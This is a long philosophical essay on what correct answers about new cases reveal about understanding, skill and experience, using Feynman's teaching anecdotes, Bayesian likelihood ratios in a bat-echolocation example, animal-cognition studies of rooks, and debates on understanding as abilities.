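# Textbook knowledge and applied understanding: what applying a taught description to new cases shows

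## What is being inferred: understanding, skill or experience

Textbook knowledge, in the everyday sense, is what a learner can repeat after a lesson, such as a definition, a law or the steps of a procedure. A learner shows applied understanding by using the same material on a case the lesson didn't cover. Teachers and examiners generally treat applied understanding as better evidence that the learner has understood the lesson, and they are usually right. The inference is harder when the lesson describes what a skill does and how it works. A person can master such a description without being able to perform the skill, so a correct answer about a new case doesn't establish whether the person has the skill or only understands the description.

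### Reciting a law and using it

The physicist Richard Feynman lectured twice in Brazil on the teaching of physics, according to *Feynman and his lectures on physics teaching in Brazil*. In the second lecture, *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America* (1963), he complained of advanced students who could state Brewster's law "in a flash". The law concerns polarised light, whose electric field swings along a single line instead of in every direction across the beam. Light that reflects off a material at one particular angle is completely polarised, with its field perpendicular to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays. The tangent of that angle equals the material's refractive index, a measure of how strongly the material bends light.

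Feynman then asked the same students to look at the sunlight reflecting from the bay. He asked what would happen if he viewed the reflection through a polaroid sheet, which passes only light polarised in one direction, and turned the sheet, but nobody knew. When they tried it, they cried out in surprise as the glare brightened and dimmed.

Water has a refractive index of about 1.33, so the angle is about 53 degrees from the vertical, and light reflected near that angle is strongly polarised too. Sunlight travels to and from the water in a vertical plane, so the electric field in the glare must be horizontal. A polaroid will therefore let most of the glare through in one position and block most of it after a quarter turn. The students had just recited this physics, and they had not simply forgotten to look out of the window. Feynman told the story at greater length in his memoir, *Surely You're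 Joking, Mr. Feynman* (1997 edition). In that version, he hints at the bay and gets no answer. He then has the students recite the law and the direction of polarisation, but they still don't answer until he tells them to look through the polaroid and turn it. He concluded that they did not know that a "medium with an index" meant a material such as water. The details deserve only moderate trust, because the two versions put the law and the bay in a different order and both are one man's recollection, told to support a complaint.

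The psychologist William James had published a very similar story decades earlier in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology*. A friend of his visits a school and asks a geography class whether the bottom of a hole hundreds of feet deep would be warmer or colder than the top. No child answers. The teacher, sure that they know, asks instead what condition the interior of the globe is in. Half the class replies at once that it is in a condition of "igneous fusion", meaning molten. Whether those children knew that the earth is hot inside depends on what counts as knowing, and the teacher plainly required less than the visitor did.

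A person can also understand a subject without being able to recite what a course teaches about it. Feynman mocked a course in which students learned the names of the four types of telescope, and admitted that he could not have listed them himself. He knew how telescopes work, and how to make and use one.

The hole and the bay were each a new case, one the teaching did not cover, so the learner has to work out the answer instead of recalling it. Psychologists use the word transfer for applying something learned in one setting to a problem in another, and they call it near or far depending on how much the two differ. How new a case is depends on what the learner has already met, and a case can be less new than it looks. Feynman sat in on an oral examination where the examiners asked a candidate what happens to light that passes at an angle through a sheet of material with a certain thickness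 and refractive index. The candidate said that it comes out parallel to its old path but displaced. When asked how far, he said he did not know but could figure it out, and he did.

Afterwards Feynman asked the candidate to imagine looking at something on the table through a book made of glass, and to say what would happen to the image if he tilted the book. The candidate said that it would swing by twice the angle of the tilt, which is the rule for a mirror. He did not see that his own calculation had covered the glass book. He had worked out his first answer, so he was doing more than reciting, but Feynman's question, unlike the examiners', was not in the vocabulary of the course.

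### Three conclusions from one correct answer

A biology student might learn from lectures how bats find their way by the echoes of their own calls. She might then use zoologists' description of a newly found species' calls and surroundings to work out correctly how it locates its prey, even though she cannot echolocate herself.

Someone might conclude from her success that she understands the description, meaning that she grasps how its parts depend on one another well enough to say what follows when one of them changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) distinguishes knowing an isolated fact from understanding, which seems to involve grasping connections. A different conclusion is that she has the skill, meaning that she can perform the activity herself. A third is that she has experienced first-hand what it is like to perceive by echo.

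Almost any combination of understanding, skill and experience is possible. A bat has the skill of echolocation but has never learned a description of it. A blind woman who found her way for years by clicking her tongue and then went deaf would have had the experience but lost the skill. A ship's depth sounder finds the seabed by echo, but few people would say it experiences doing so.

The student's answer is good evidence that she understands the description, because understanding how its parts connect should let her answer correctly about a new bat, while memorising the sentences probably would not. It is weak evidence that she can echolocate, since answering a question about a bat uses none of the hearing that echolocation needs. It is even weaker evidence that she has first-hand experience of echolocation, because everything in it came from the lectures and the zoologists' report, and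 she could have given it without ever perceiving anything by echo.

That ranking does not hold for every skill. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, lists solving an equation with dancing the tango and riding a bike as things a person can know how to do. When a pupil solves an unfamiliar equation by a taught method, applying the description is itself a performance of the skill. A person can pass the test without having the skill when the two require different abilities, and for echolocation those abilities are almost entirely different.

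Much of the disagreement over cases like the student's comes from confusing one conclusion with another. One person says that she obviously knows how echolocation works, another says that she has never echolocated, and they argue as though only one of them could be right. The confusion is easy in English because "she knows how bats echolocate" and "she knows how to echolocate" sound similar.

Feynman made several complaints at once. In the lecture, he objected that students who memorise laws cannot apply them, learn no techniques with their hands, and miss the beauty of nature. In the memoir, he attacked a textbook for defining triboluminescence as the light that crystals emit when crushed, without telling readers to crush a lump of sugar with pliers in the dark and look for the bluish flash. He wanted students to experience nature as well as learn an account of it. These aims are all reasonable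 for a physics course, but they are separate. A student who had never held a polaroid but predicted the dimming glare from Brewster's law alone would fully answer the complaint about applying laws, but none of the others.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers distinguish "knowing that" from "knowing how". Knowing that is knowledge of facts, such as that Turin is in Italy or that bats emit calls. Knowing how is knowledge of how to do something, such as play the piano or make a pie. Introductory courses usually add a third kind, acquaintance, which is how one knows one's mother or a pet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. These three kinds fit the three conclusions about the biology student only loosely. Understanding a description takes more than knowing facts, and being acquainted with a friend is not much like having felt what an activity is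 like from the inside. Philosophers also still dispute whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction between knowing how and knowing that its modern importance. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) complained that philosophers either ignored knowing how or tried to reduce it to the discovery of facts. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all on demand but still plays stupidly. Ryle saw two ways this could happen. The right maxim may not come to mind when the player needs it, or he may think of it but not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. Feynman's students had the second problem, since they had just stated the law and the water was in front of them.

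Ryle also argued that a person does not properly know even a plain fact unless they can use it. Suppose a man once learned the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it from a list. He cannot work out how far the village of Nettlebed is from Oxford when he is told how far it is from Henley. He also cannot give the distance from Oxford to Banbury when a map shows him that it is about the same as the distance to Henley. Ryle thought we would say that this man no longer knows the distance to Henley, or has stored it where he cannot get at it. He called merely being able to recite a fact "museum-possession" of knowledge, and being able to use it "workshop-possession".

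The biology student can apply her account of echolocation to new cases. Applying a description is itself a kind of know-how, which complicates any neat division between know-how and knowledge of descriptions and facts. She knows how to reason with the account but not how to find a moth in the dark. If an observer watches her reason and reports that she "has the know-how", the report is true of her reasoning, but a listener will very likely take it to mean that she can find the moth.

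### How the evidence can lose its force

The student's answer is defeasible evidence for whichever conclusion an observer draws, meaning that it supports the conclusion but can lose its force when the observer learns more. Most everyday evidence is defeasible. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock gives the example of a wall that looks grey. Its appearance makes it reasonable to believe that the wall is grey, but it may be a white wall in dim light.

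Support of this kind can fail in two ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits Pollock with distinguishing them. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. If a wall looks grey but the decorator says that she painted it white last week, her word is a reason to think that it is not grey, and has to be weighed against how the wall looks. An undercutting defeater only removes the support. Pollock's example in *Justification and Defeat* is an object that looks red under red lights, which can make things of other colours look red. Learning about the lights is not a reason to think that the object is some other colour, since red things look red in red light too, but it means that looking red no longer supports the belief that the object is red.

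Both can happen to the biology student. Her lecturer might discover that a revision sheet she had read the night before included the new bat and the right answer. That undercuts the evidence. She may still understand the account, but her answer no longer shows that she does, so the lecturer should ask her about a different bat. If she says instead, a minute later, that a nearer object sends back a later echo, the lecturer has a rebutting defeater, because someone who understood the account would say that only by a slip. The examination candidate's answer about the glass book counts against him in this second way. It is some reason to think that he did not understand refraction, not just a reason to discount his calculation.

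Feynman's conclusion about his own class can be questioned in the same way. He took the students' silence as a sign that they did not understand, as silence after an easy question generally is. But he also reported in the same lecture that Brazilian students hid their doubts because classmates would ridicule anyone who seemed unsure, so some of the silent students may have known the answer but not wanted to risk giving it. The students' surprise when the glare dimmed is better evidence for his conclusion than their silence, since anyone who had privately predicted the effect would have been less surprised.

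Evidence against one conclusion may not count against another. If the biology student clicks her tongue in a dark room and walks into the door, that is a reason to deny that she can echolocate, but it has almost no bearing on whether she understood the lectures on how bats do it.

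## Why success on a new case counts as evidence

The biology student's right answer about the new bat is evidence that she understands the lectures, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have led her to the answer. An observer therefore has to compare understanding with other possible explanations.

Suppose the lectures explained that a bat's call travels out and back, so the distance to an object is half the echo's delay multiplied by the speed of sound. The lecturer then describes the newly found species and gives the delays of the echoes that one bat received from a moth, a branch and a cave wall. He asks the student to put the three in order of distance, and she does so correctly.

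The student may have worked out her answer from the lectures' account, or she may have memorised the answers to earlier questions and guessed at this one. Or she may have used a shortcut, a rule or cue that gives right answers on the cases tested without using the principle taught. Hers might be "the later the echo, the farther the object", which she could have picked up from the lecturer's examples without connecting it with the speed of sound. Real pupils pick up rules that happen to work on their homework in much the same way.

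### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability theory that relates how probable a hypothesis is after some evidence comes in to how probable it was before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a version for comparing two rival hypotheses. Write U for the hypothesis that the student understands, M for the hypothesis that she memorised answers, and E for her right answer. Then:

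P(U | E) / P(M | E) = [P(U) / P(M)] × [P(E | U) / P(E | M)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(U) is the prior probability that she understands, before the lecturer hears her answer, and P(U | E) is the posterior probability, afterwards. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. The other two fractions are odds, so by the rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

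The probability that she both understands and answers correctly equals P(E | U) × P(U) and also P(U | E) × P(E), so the two products are equal. The same holds for M. Dividing one equation by the other gives the rule and removes P(E), the overall probability of a right answer, which is usually hard to estimate.

A student's answer affects the comparison between understanding and memorising only through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that answer if the student understands divided by its probability if the student has memorised. A ratio above 1 favours understanding, and a ratio below 1 favours memorising. A hard question is a useful test only if the two groups differ in how often they get it right. If half of the students who understand get it right, but only one in twenty of those who memorised do, the ratio for a correct answer is 10. If the question is so obscure that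 one in ten of either group gets it right, the ratio is 1, and the lecturer can't use the answer to judge which group the student belongs to.

### Five right answers

Based on earlier classes, the lecturer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the student understands, a 0.3 chance that the student has memorised answers, and a 0.2 chance that the student is using the shortcut. For simplicity, we assume that exactly one of these is true.

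If she understands, she has a 0.9 chance of getting an ordinary new case right, which allows for slips. If she memorised answers, her chance is 0.2, slightly better than guessing among the six possible orders. If she uses the shortcut, her chance is also 0.9, because when a bat calls in air, a later echo does come from something farther away.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the theorem, shows how to apply the odds form to several hypotheses at once. The prior odds of understanding, memorising and the shortcut are 5 : 3 : 2. Multiplying each by the chance of a right answer under that hypothesis gives 4.5 : 0.6 : 1.8. After a right answer, the probability of understanding is therefore 4.5/6.9, or about 0.65. The table shows what happens as the lecturer asks more questions.

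| Right answers so far | Understanding | Memorised answers | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| One ordinary new case | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Five ordinary new cases | 0.71 | 0.0002 | 0.29 |
| Five ordinary cases and one discriminating case | 0.96 | under 0.0001 | 0.04 |

The odds of understanding against memorising start at 5 to 3. Each ordinary success multiplies them by 4.5, so they pass 3,000 to 1 after five successes. The likelihood ratio between understanding and the shortcut is 1 for each success, so those odds stay at 5 to 2. Once memorising is almost ruled out, the probability of understanding is about 0.714, and more questions of the same kind can't raise it above that. The probability of the shortcut also rises, from 0.20 to 0.29.

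Using new cases cuts the memoriser's chance of success to 0.2, but it doesn't lower the chance for someone using a rule that works equally well on new bats and old ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that prior probabilities usually matter less as evidence accumulates. This happens only when the hypotheses make different predictions about the evidence. The limit of 5/7 reflects only how likely the lecturer first thought understanding was, compared with the shortcut. A colleague who had thought the two equally likely would get no further than one half, whether the student answered five questions or five hundred.

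### Discriminating cases

The lecturer needs a discriminating case, one where understanding and a particular shortcut lead to different answers. Suppose the lecturer reminds the student that sound travels more than four times as fast in water as in air, then describes three echoes. One bat hears an echo from a moth after 12 milliseconds, another bat hears one from a tree after 18, and a dolphin hears one from a fish after 10. The lecturer asks which object is nearest to the animal that called, and which is farthest.

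The shortcut puts the fish nearest, but the principle in the lectures puts it farthest, at about 7.5 metres, with the moth at about 2 and the tree at about 3. A student who relies on the shortcut will get this right only by a lucky slip, say with a chance of 0.1, while one who understands has a chance of 0.9, so the likelihood ratio for a correct answer is 9. If the student has already answered five ordinary questions correctly, a correct answer here raises the odds that she understands from 5:2 to 45:2, and the probability from 0.71 to about 0.96. A wrong answer lowers the probability to about 0.22, despite her five earlier successes.

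The dolphin question would have been worth asking first. A right answer to it alone would have raised the probability of understanding from 0.5 to 0.85, more than any number of ordinary questions could. Right answers to it and one ordinary question would have raised it to 0.93. Here, varying the questions adds more evidence than asking more of them, but only if they vary on a point where the rival explanations predict different answers. An examination about bats from five continents, with calls of five different pitches, would look varied, but a student using the shortcut could answer every question.

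Physicists were in a similar position when they had to choose between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's. The two theories give such similar predictions for falling stones that dropping more of them would not have helped. Their predictions differ for starlight that passes close to the sun. Einstein's theory implies that the sun bends this light by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Newton's implies half as much bending if light has gravitational mass, and none if it does not. During the eclipse of 1919, Arthur Eddington's group measured 1.61 arcseconds, give or take 0.31, and Andrew Crommelin's measured 1.98, give or take 0.12. Both figures are much closer to Einstein's prediction than to either of Newton's.

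### Which rivals are plausible

The same answers can be stronger evidence of understanding for one student than for another. If a student missed the lecturer's examples and had little chance to pick up the rule about delays, the lecturer might assign a probability of 0.5 to understanding, 0.45 to memorising and only 0.05 to the shortcut. Five ordinary successes would then raise the probability of understanding to 0.91. If a tutor had instead drilled her in putting echoes in order, the lecturer might still assign 0.5 to understanding, but 0.1 to memorising and 0.4 to the shortcut. The same five successes would then raise the probability of understanding only to 0.56.

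The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes the philosopher Julian Reiss's general account of evidence, in which how well evidence warrants a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives the investigators have eliminated and how compelling those alternatives were. An examiner does not need to rule out mistakes that no student would make, so a few well-chosen "keystone questions" may be enough to test people but not a language model, which may go wrong in ways that people do not.

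The arithmetic also assumes that the answers are independent, meaning that once we fix which hypothesis is true, one right answer does not make the next more likely. Separate experiments usually meet this condition, but answers from one student often do not. If a memoriser got the first question right because her revision sheet covered the new species, she will probably get the next four right too if they are about the same species. Her five right answers are then only slightly stronger evidence of understanding than one would be.

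The lecturer may also have missed a rival hypothesis. The figure of 0.96 is correct only if the three hypotheses on the list are the only possibilities, and any addition to the list can only lower it. Suppose there was also a 0.05 chance that a friend who understands echolocation was sending the student answers by phone, and the lecturer scales down the probabilities of the other three hypotheses to make room. The friend would have a 0.9 chance of answering each question correctly, including the one about dolphins. The six successes then raise the probability that the student understands to only 0.87, and no question about echoes could raise it much above 0.90, so the lecturer would do better to take away the phone than to ask more questions.

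Someone can always invent a rival explanation that fits all the evidence perfectly, and only a low prior probability, not the likelihood, can rule it out. But some rivals that nobody has listed turn out to be reasonable. Scrub jays that hide food while another bird is watching often come back later and move it. One explanation was that they reason about what the onlooker knows and intends, and another was that they have learned to associate onlookers with theft. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, describe a simulation by Elske van der Vaart and colleagues that added a third, in which onlookers make a bird more stressed and stress makes it hide and move food more often. The simulated birds behaved like real ones in the laboratory.

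### A rival that fits almost any success

When an animal solves a physical problem, researchers who study animal minds ask whether it reasoned about causes or relied on associative learning, which is hard to rule out. Associative learning links one stimulus with another, as when a dog comes to salivate at the sound of a bell, or links an action with its outcome. Researchers commonly treat it as the "null hypothesis", which they must reject before they credit an animal with causal reasoning. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Marta Halina argues that the standard tests do not reject it.

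Halina's main example is an experiment on rooks by Amanda Seed and colleagues (2006). Each bird had to get food out of a transparent tube without losing it in a trap. The tube also had a decoy, which looked like a trap but was harmless. In one version the food slid over the decoy, and in the other it fell through and out at the bottom, where the bird could reach it. Four rooks trained on each version. Seven of the eight learned to get the food, and all seven then solved the version they had not trained on.

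A rule about one particular decoy could not have worked on both tubes, but a rule about black discs could, because the working trap in each tube had a black disc at the bottom. Seed and colleagues therefore built two more tubes in which the old decoys had become working traps and no trap had a disc, so the black-disc rule could not solve them. They designed the tubes so that no single visible cue would solve both. Only one of the seven rooks, Guillem, solved them. The researchers suggested tentatively that Guillem might have understood how the traps worked and that the other six probably had not, although all seven had passed the earlier test.

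Guillem's success counts against simple rules about cues. Halina argues that it does not count against "unlimited associative learning", a much more powerful kind. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define it by five abilities:

- learning about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow thing that buzzes and has a certain smell
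- learning about a stimulus that is new to the animal
- linking one learned signal to another, so that associations form long chains
- connecting two events with a gap in time between them
- quickly revising how good or bad something is when circumstances change

The learning is "unlimited" in the sense that no animal could live long enough to form all the associations it is able to form. Birch and colleagues report the conjecture that most vertebrates have it, along with octopuses, honey bees and some other invertebrates. Researchers have mostly tested the five abilities separately, so the evidence that any species has all five is indirect.

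An animal that can associate almost anything with anything needs a way to pick out the associations worth learning. In the model Halina uses, the animal constantly predicts what it will sense, learns from its errors, and gives more weight to errors that are reliable guides. Crows and ravens spend much of their youth handling objects. They will find that solid things never pass through each other and that unsupported things fall, while they learn very little from a barrier's colour. A rook that has learned these regularities should expect food to slide over a solid surface and drop through a gap, even in a tube it has never seen.

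If Halina is right, a rook with unlimited associative learning is about as likely to solve a new tube as a rook that reasons about causes, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for the trap tubes and for almost any other new arrangement of solid objects. Changing the visible cues would make no difference, because the animal is not relying on them.

The failures fit unlimited associative learning less well. If the theory makes success on a new tube likely, it must make failure unlikely, and six of the seven birds failed. Halina accepts that the failures are puzzling and mentions, as Seed and colleagues did, that the task may have been too unlike anything rooks meet in nature. That may be correct, but the probabilities of passing and failing add up to 1, so a theory that allows for either result cannot make both likely. Causal reasoning explains these results more easily, since Guillem may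 have been the only bird capable of it, whereas unlimited associative learning is supposed to be common to nearly all vertebrates. A defender of unlimited associative learning could answer that the seven birds had learned different things before the experiment.

Starzak and Gray, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complain that associative explanations can be constructed after the fact for every experimental result. An explanation of that kind deserves a low prior probability. Unlimited associative learning deserves a higher one, because its proponents described it independently of the trap-tube experiments and Halina gives a mechanism by which it would work. Researchers still dispute how much it can explain. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on birds, concludes that association alone does not guide all of their intelligent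 behaviour.

### Dropping the null hypothesis

Rather than call for harder tests that unlimited associative learning would fail, Halina concludes that researchers should stop treating any associative explanation as a null hypothesis. In statistics, the null hypothesis is typically that the factor under study made no difference and that other sources of variation explain the results. The experiment's design justifies requiring researchers to reject that hypothesis first. An associative explanation, like one based on causal reasoning, is a claim about what causes an animal's behaviour, so researchers should assess both on equal terms.

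Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A researcher who then chooses associative learning as the explanation is relying entirely on a prior judgement and needs to give reasons for it. One possible reason is that associative learning is widespread among the rook's evolutionary relatives, so rooks probably have it too. Halina accepts that this may make it the better of the two explanations. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich has objected that the argument risks being circular, since associative learning will look widespread if researchers choose it whenever the evidence fits both explanations equally well.

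Using a default model also discards information about how strong the evidence is. *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology* points out that a model chosen as the null on the basis of evidence gets the same privilege whether it wins "by an inch or a mile". Assigning odds to the models instead preserves the size of the lead.

Halina also objects that two hypotheses are too few. Even a decisive result against associative learning would not establish human-like causal reasoning, because something else might explain the behaviour. Seed and colleagues suggested that Guillem might be able to reason about solid objects but not about gravity. An animal might also learn causal facts by association and then combine them in some other way.

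Halina therefore recommends "signature testing", in which researchers study an animal's errors, biases and limits as well as its successes. Two hypotheses that make success equally likely may still make different errors likely. But the experiments run so far may not distinguish them. For example, Voudouris and colleagues describe two computer models of memory in birds that store food. In one, the bird mentally replays the past event, and in the other it only associates places and times with states such as hunger. Both models matched what real birds did in the laboratory.

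The biology student's mistakes would be informative in the same way. The shortcut produces only one of the five wrong orders for the moth, the tree and the fish, with the fish nearest, then the moth and then the tree. If she gives that order, the lecturer has good evidence that she used the shortcut.

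## Whether understanding consists in the ability to handle new cases

The calculations with Bayes' rule treated the biology student's understanding as separate from her right answers, as an infection is separate from the fever it causes. Several philosophers reject this model. They think the ability to work out new cases is at least part of understanding, not just a result of it. If they are right, a lecturer who watches the student reason about a new bat is seeing some of her understanding, and it may seem that he can no longer be wrong about whether she has it.

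### Abilities instead of feelings

Understanding often comes with an "aha" feeling, but people can have that feeling and be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Frank Keil points out that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they don't. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that a person can also understand without having the feeling.

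De Regt, Catherine Elgin and Daniel Wilkenfeld look instead at what people can do when they understand something, such as apply what they have grasped to new cases. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the rest.

These philosophers describe the ability differently. For de Regt, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline, without an exact calculation. The biology student would pass this test by saying that an echo returns sooner in water than in air, before working out how much sooner. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The Mark of Understanding*, suggest that de Regt excludes exact calculation because people can calculate without knowing what they are doing, but they do not object to exactness itself. Wilkenfeld's account requires the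 person to have a mental representation of the thing that she could alter slightly to make another, which would let her draw good inferences about the thing or manipulate it. The student might picture a call travelling out and back through air, then replace the air with water.

Stephen Grimm argues that understanding should bring the ability to handle new cases because grasping how the parts of something depend on one another already involves anticipating which changes will affect the other parts and which will not. Sound travels faster in warm air, so on a warm night the echo of a bat's call from a given branch comes back slightly sooner. A louder call makes the echo louder but no earlier. A student who correctly predicts the effect of the warm night but thinks that a louder call brings the echo back sooner has added a dependence that does not exist.

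Wilkenfeld objected that this account must be incomplete, because mathematical facts could not have been different. The square root of 2, for example, had to be irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove answer that one can still change the example and ask about the square root of 3.

The usual proof that √2 is irrational starts by assuming that √2 = a/b, with the fraction in its lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even and equals 2c for some whole number c. Substituting gives b² = 2c², so b is also even, and the fraction was not in its lowest terms. The same steps work for 3, with "divisible by 3" in place of "even". They cannot all work for 4, because its square root is 2. Here a² = 4b², so a is even, but substituting 2c for a gives only b² = c², which does not make b even. A student who has memorised the proof may repeat it for 4 and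 conclude that √4 is irrational, while one who understands it can find the step that fails.

Alison Hills gives a fuller list of abilities, which she calls "cognitive control". Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding: not know-how*, regards it as the most demanding account of this kind. Hills considers someone who believes that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. He may have accepted the whole sentence from somebody else, with only a dim sense of how its two halves connect. To understand why something is so (call it p, and the reason for it q), a person must, in the right circumstances, be able to:

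- follow someone else's explanation of p
- explain p in her own words
- infer p from q
- infer a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′
- give q as the explanation when she learns that p
- give q′ as the explanation when she learns that p′

The fourth and sixth abilities concern new cases. Someone who understands the reason for giving to charity should be able to see that it also supports giving a freezing person a coat, but not donating to a wealthy opera house. The man who only accepted the sentence might recommend both, because both are gifts.

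### The abilities or what lies behind them

Most participants in this debate expect a person who understands to have abilities of this sort. They disagree about whether the abilities make up the understanding or are symptoms of a mental state that produces them. Hills favours the first view but leaves the question open. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove defend the first view outright. On their account, a person understands something if she has enough of the abilities appropriate to it in the context.

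They argue first that nobody can inspect another person's mental states. If understanding geometry meant having the right things in mind, only Euclid could have known whether he understood it, and he might have been mistaken. We can observe only what people do, including what they say about their own thinking.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Doctors recognised many infections by their symptoms long before anyone could see a bacterium, but the infections were not the symptoms. Abilities are not fully observable either, because having one means that one would succeed in circumstances that may never arise. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that an observer at least sees parts of an ability, namely the acts that belong to it, but sees no part of a mental state. On their view, a right answer is therefore direct though incomplete evidence of an ability.

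Their other argument is better. The only way to say which mental state is the correct one for understanding why √2 is irrational is to ask which states let people prove it, criticise bad proofs and deal with the case of √3. If someone did all this superbly with a very different mental state, we would add hers to the list of correct states rather than deny that she understood.

That shows that we identify the relevant states by what they enable, but not quite that understanding is nothing more than the abilities. We call arsenic a poison because of what it does to people, and would call anything else that did the same a poison, but a poison is still a substance and not an effect. Similarly, Wilkenfeld requires a representation but identifies the right kind by the abilities it brings. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove object that whether someone understands then always depends on the abilities alone,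 so the representation adds nothing. It adds nothing when a lecturer is marking answers, but it may help a psychologist explain why one student succeeds with bats, dolphins and ships' depth sounders, and another only with bats.

The views also differ over people who can't explain what they do. Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding something requires understanding that you understand it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove think this too strict, and cite the mathematician Reuben Hersh, who wrote that students learn what a proof is by watching professors, who can't say what it is either. It would be odd to conclude that mathematicians don't understand proof. If a biology student orders every set of echoes correctly, on land and in water, but struggles to explain why, she lacks one valuable ability and so understands less well than she might, whereas Zagzebski would have to say that she doesn't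 understand at all.

### Whether ordinary knowledge takes the same abilities

Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities but denies that this makes it a kind of know-how. She adapts an example from Duncan Pritchard. A man's house burns down, and the fire marshal explains that old 9-volt batteries sparked and set fire to the box they were in. The man tells his young daughter only that the house burned down because old batteries caught fire. The daughter now knows the cause, but many philosophers say that she doesn't understand why the house burned down, because she can't explain it or apply what she knows to another case. They conclude that understanding requires know-how as well as knowledge of facts.

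Sullivan replies that knowing facts also requires abilities. Mel knows that a traffic light is red because he can see it, and he would have got it right if it had been green. Jane doesn't know that it is red, because she only guesses correctly. Sullivan thinks all six of Hills's abilities are like Mel's rather than like a potter's ability to centre clay on a wheel, which no number of instructional videos can guarantee.

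The fourth of Hills's abilities, inferring p′ from q′, seems the hardest for her to explain this way. She argues that it comes with any knowledge, because a person who knows something must be able to get it right even if conditions were slightly different. Anyone who knows that 9-volt batteries caused the fire should therefore also be able to conclude that AA batteries would not have caused it.

Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, thinks this confuses the abilities a person uses to gain knowledge with those she acquires when she comes to understand. Suppose Alice reads in a chemistry textbook, which she has good reason to trust, that ammonia is polar because its molecule is shaped like a pyramid. (A polar molecule is slightly negative on one side and slightly positive on the other.) By using her ability to judge textbooks, Alice has learned why ammonia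 is polar, in the sense that she knows the cause. If she then learns that a water molecule is bent, she may still not know whether water is polar. Water is polar, and if she could work that out from the molecule's shape, Morita would say that she also understood why ammonia is polar.

Morita seems to be right about this. Mel tracks the colour of the light by looking at it, whereas Alice tracks the facts about ammonia through other people. Had the molecule been flat and symmetrical, it would not have been polar, and Alice would have read that in her textbook and believed it. Her belief is reliable enough for knowledge, although she has not worked anything out herself. To find out whether she can, an examiner might ask her whether carbon dioxide is polar. It is not, because its molecule is straight and the pulls of its two oxygen atoms cancel.

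Some "what if" questions are so easy that knowledge without understanding is enough to answer them. Morita discusses an example from Xingming Hu in which a child believes that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but can't say what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu says that she doesn't even know the cause. Morita agrees, but attributes this to her not yet grasping what "because" means. Anyone who has grasped that can answer the same question about any cause. The homeowner's daughter could say that there would have been no fire without the batteries, and still be no closer to understanding the fire.

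Hills also thinks a person can understand why something is so without knowing why. She imagines a reader who concludes from a good history book that Napoleon was a great general, and who can also explain why Wellington and Marlborough were great generals. A teacher he trusts then tells him, out of dislike for Napoleon, that Napoleon was not a great leader, and the reader ignores him. Hills says the reader still understands why Napoleon was great but no longer knows why, because he has ignored what seemed to be good evidence. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, does not share this intuition and finds it just as natural to say that the reader only thinks he understands. If Hills is right, the reader's success with Wellington and Marlborough is evidence of understanding but not of knowledge.

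Kareem Khalifa goes further than Sullivan and doubts that philosophers need a separate theory of understanding. In *EMU and inference*, Newman (2013) tries to show that they do. He imagines teaching his four-year-old daughter a familiar account of flight, in which a wing's curved top and flat bottom make air move at different speeds, so the pressure is greater underneath. She knows what the words mean, believes every sentence and can repeat them all, but stares blankly when he asks how a hang-glider stays up. His university students, given the same account, see that a hang-glider works the same way. Newman concludes that the students have know-how the child lacks.

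Khalifa, in *EMU Defended*, answers that the students simply know more facts. They know that a pressure difference explains the flight of hang-gliders as well as aeroplanes, and they know in more detail how the wing produces lift. He agrees that people need abilities to gain such knowledge, but says that these abilities, which he elsewhere calls "especially unspecial", are only the reliable ones involved in knowing any correct explanation.

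The students could not handle new cases with facts alone. They would need an endless supply to cover every flying object that anyone might ask about, a problem that Delarivière and Van Kerkhove raise for accounts that treat understanding as stored propositions. Adding a fact about how to use the others would not help. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise that it follows, and then another that it follows from those, without end. To reach the conclusion, the tortoise has to make an inference at some point instead of asking for another premise. Khalifa can accept this, because his account allows for inference, but then he and Newman agree about what the students do when they hear of a hang-glider, and disagree mainly about whether it needs its own theory. Both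 would expect a student who understood the account to do better on the hang-glider than one who had memorised it, so the lecturer's likelihood ratio is the same whichever of them is right.

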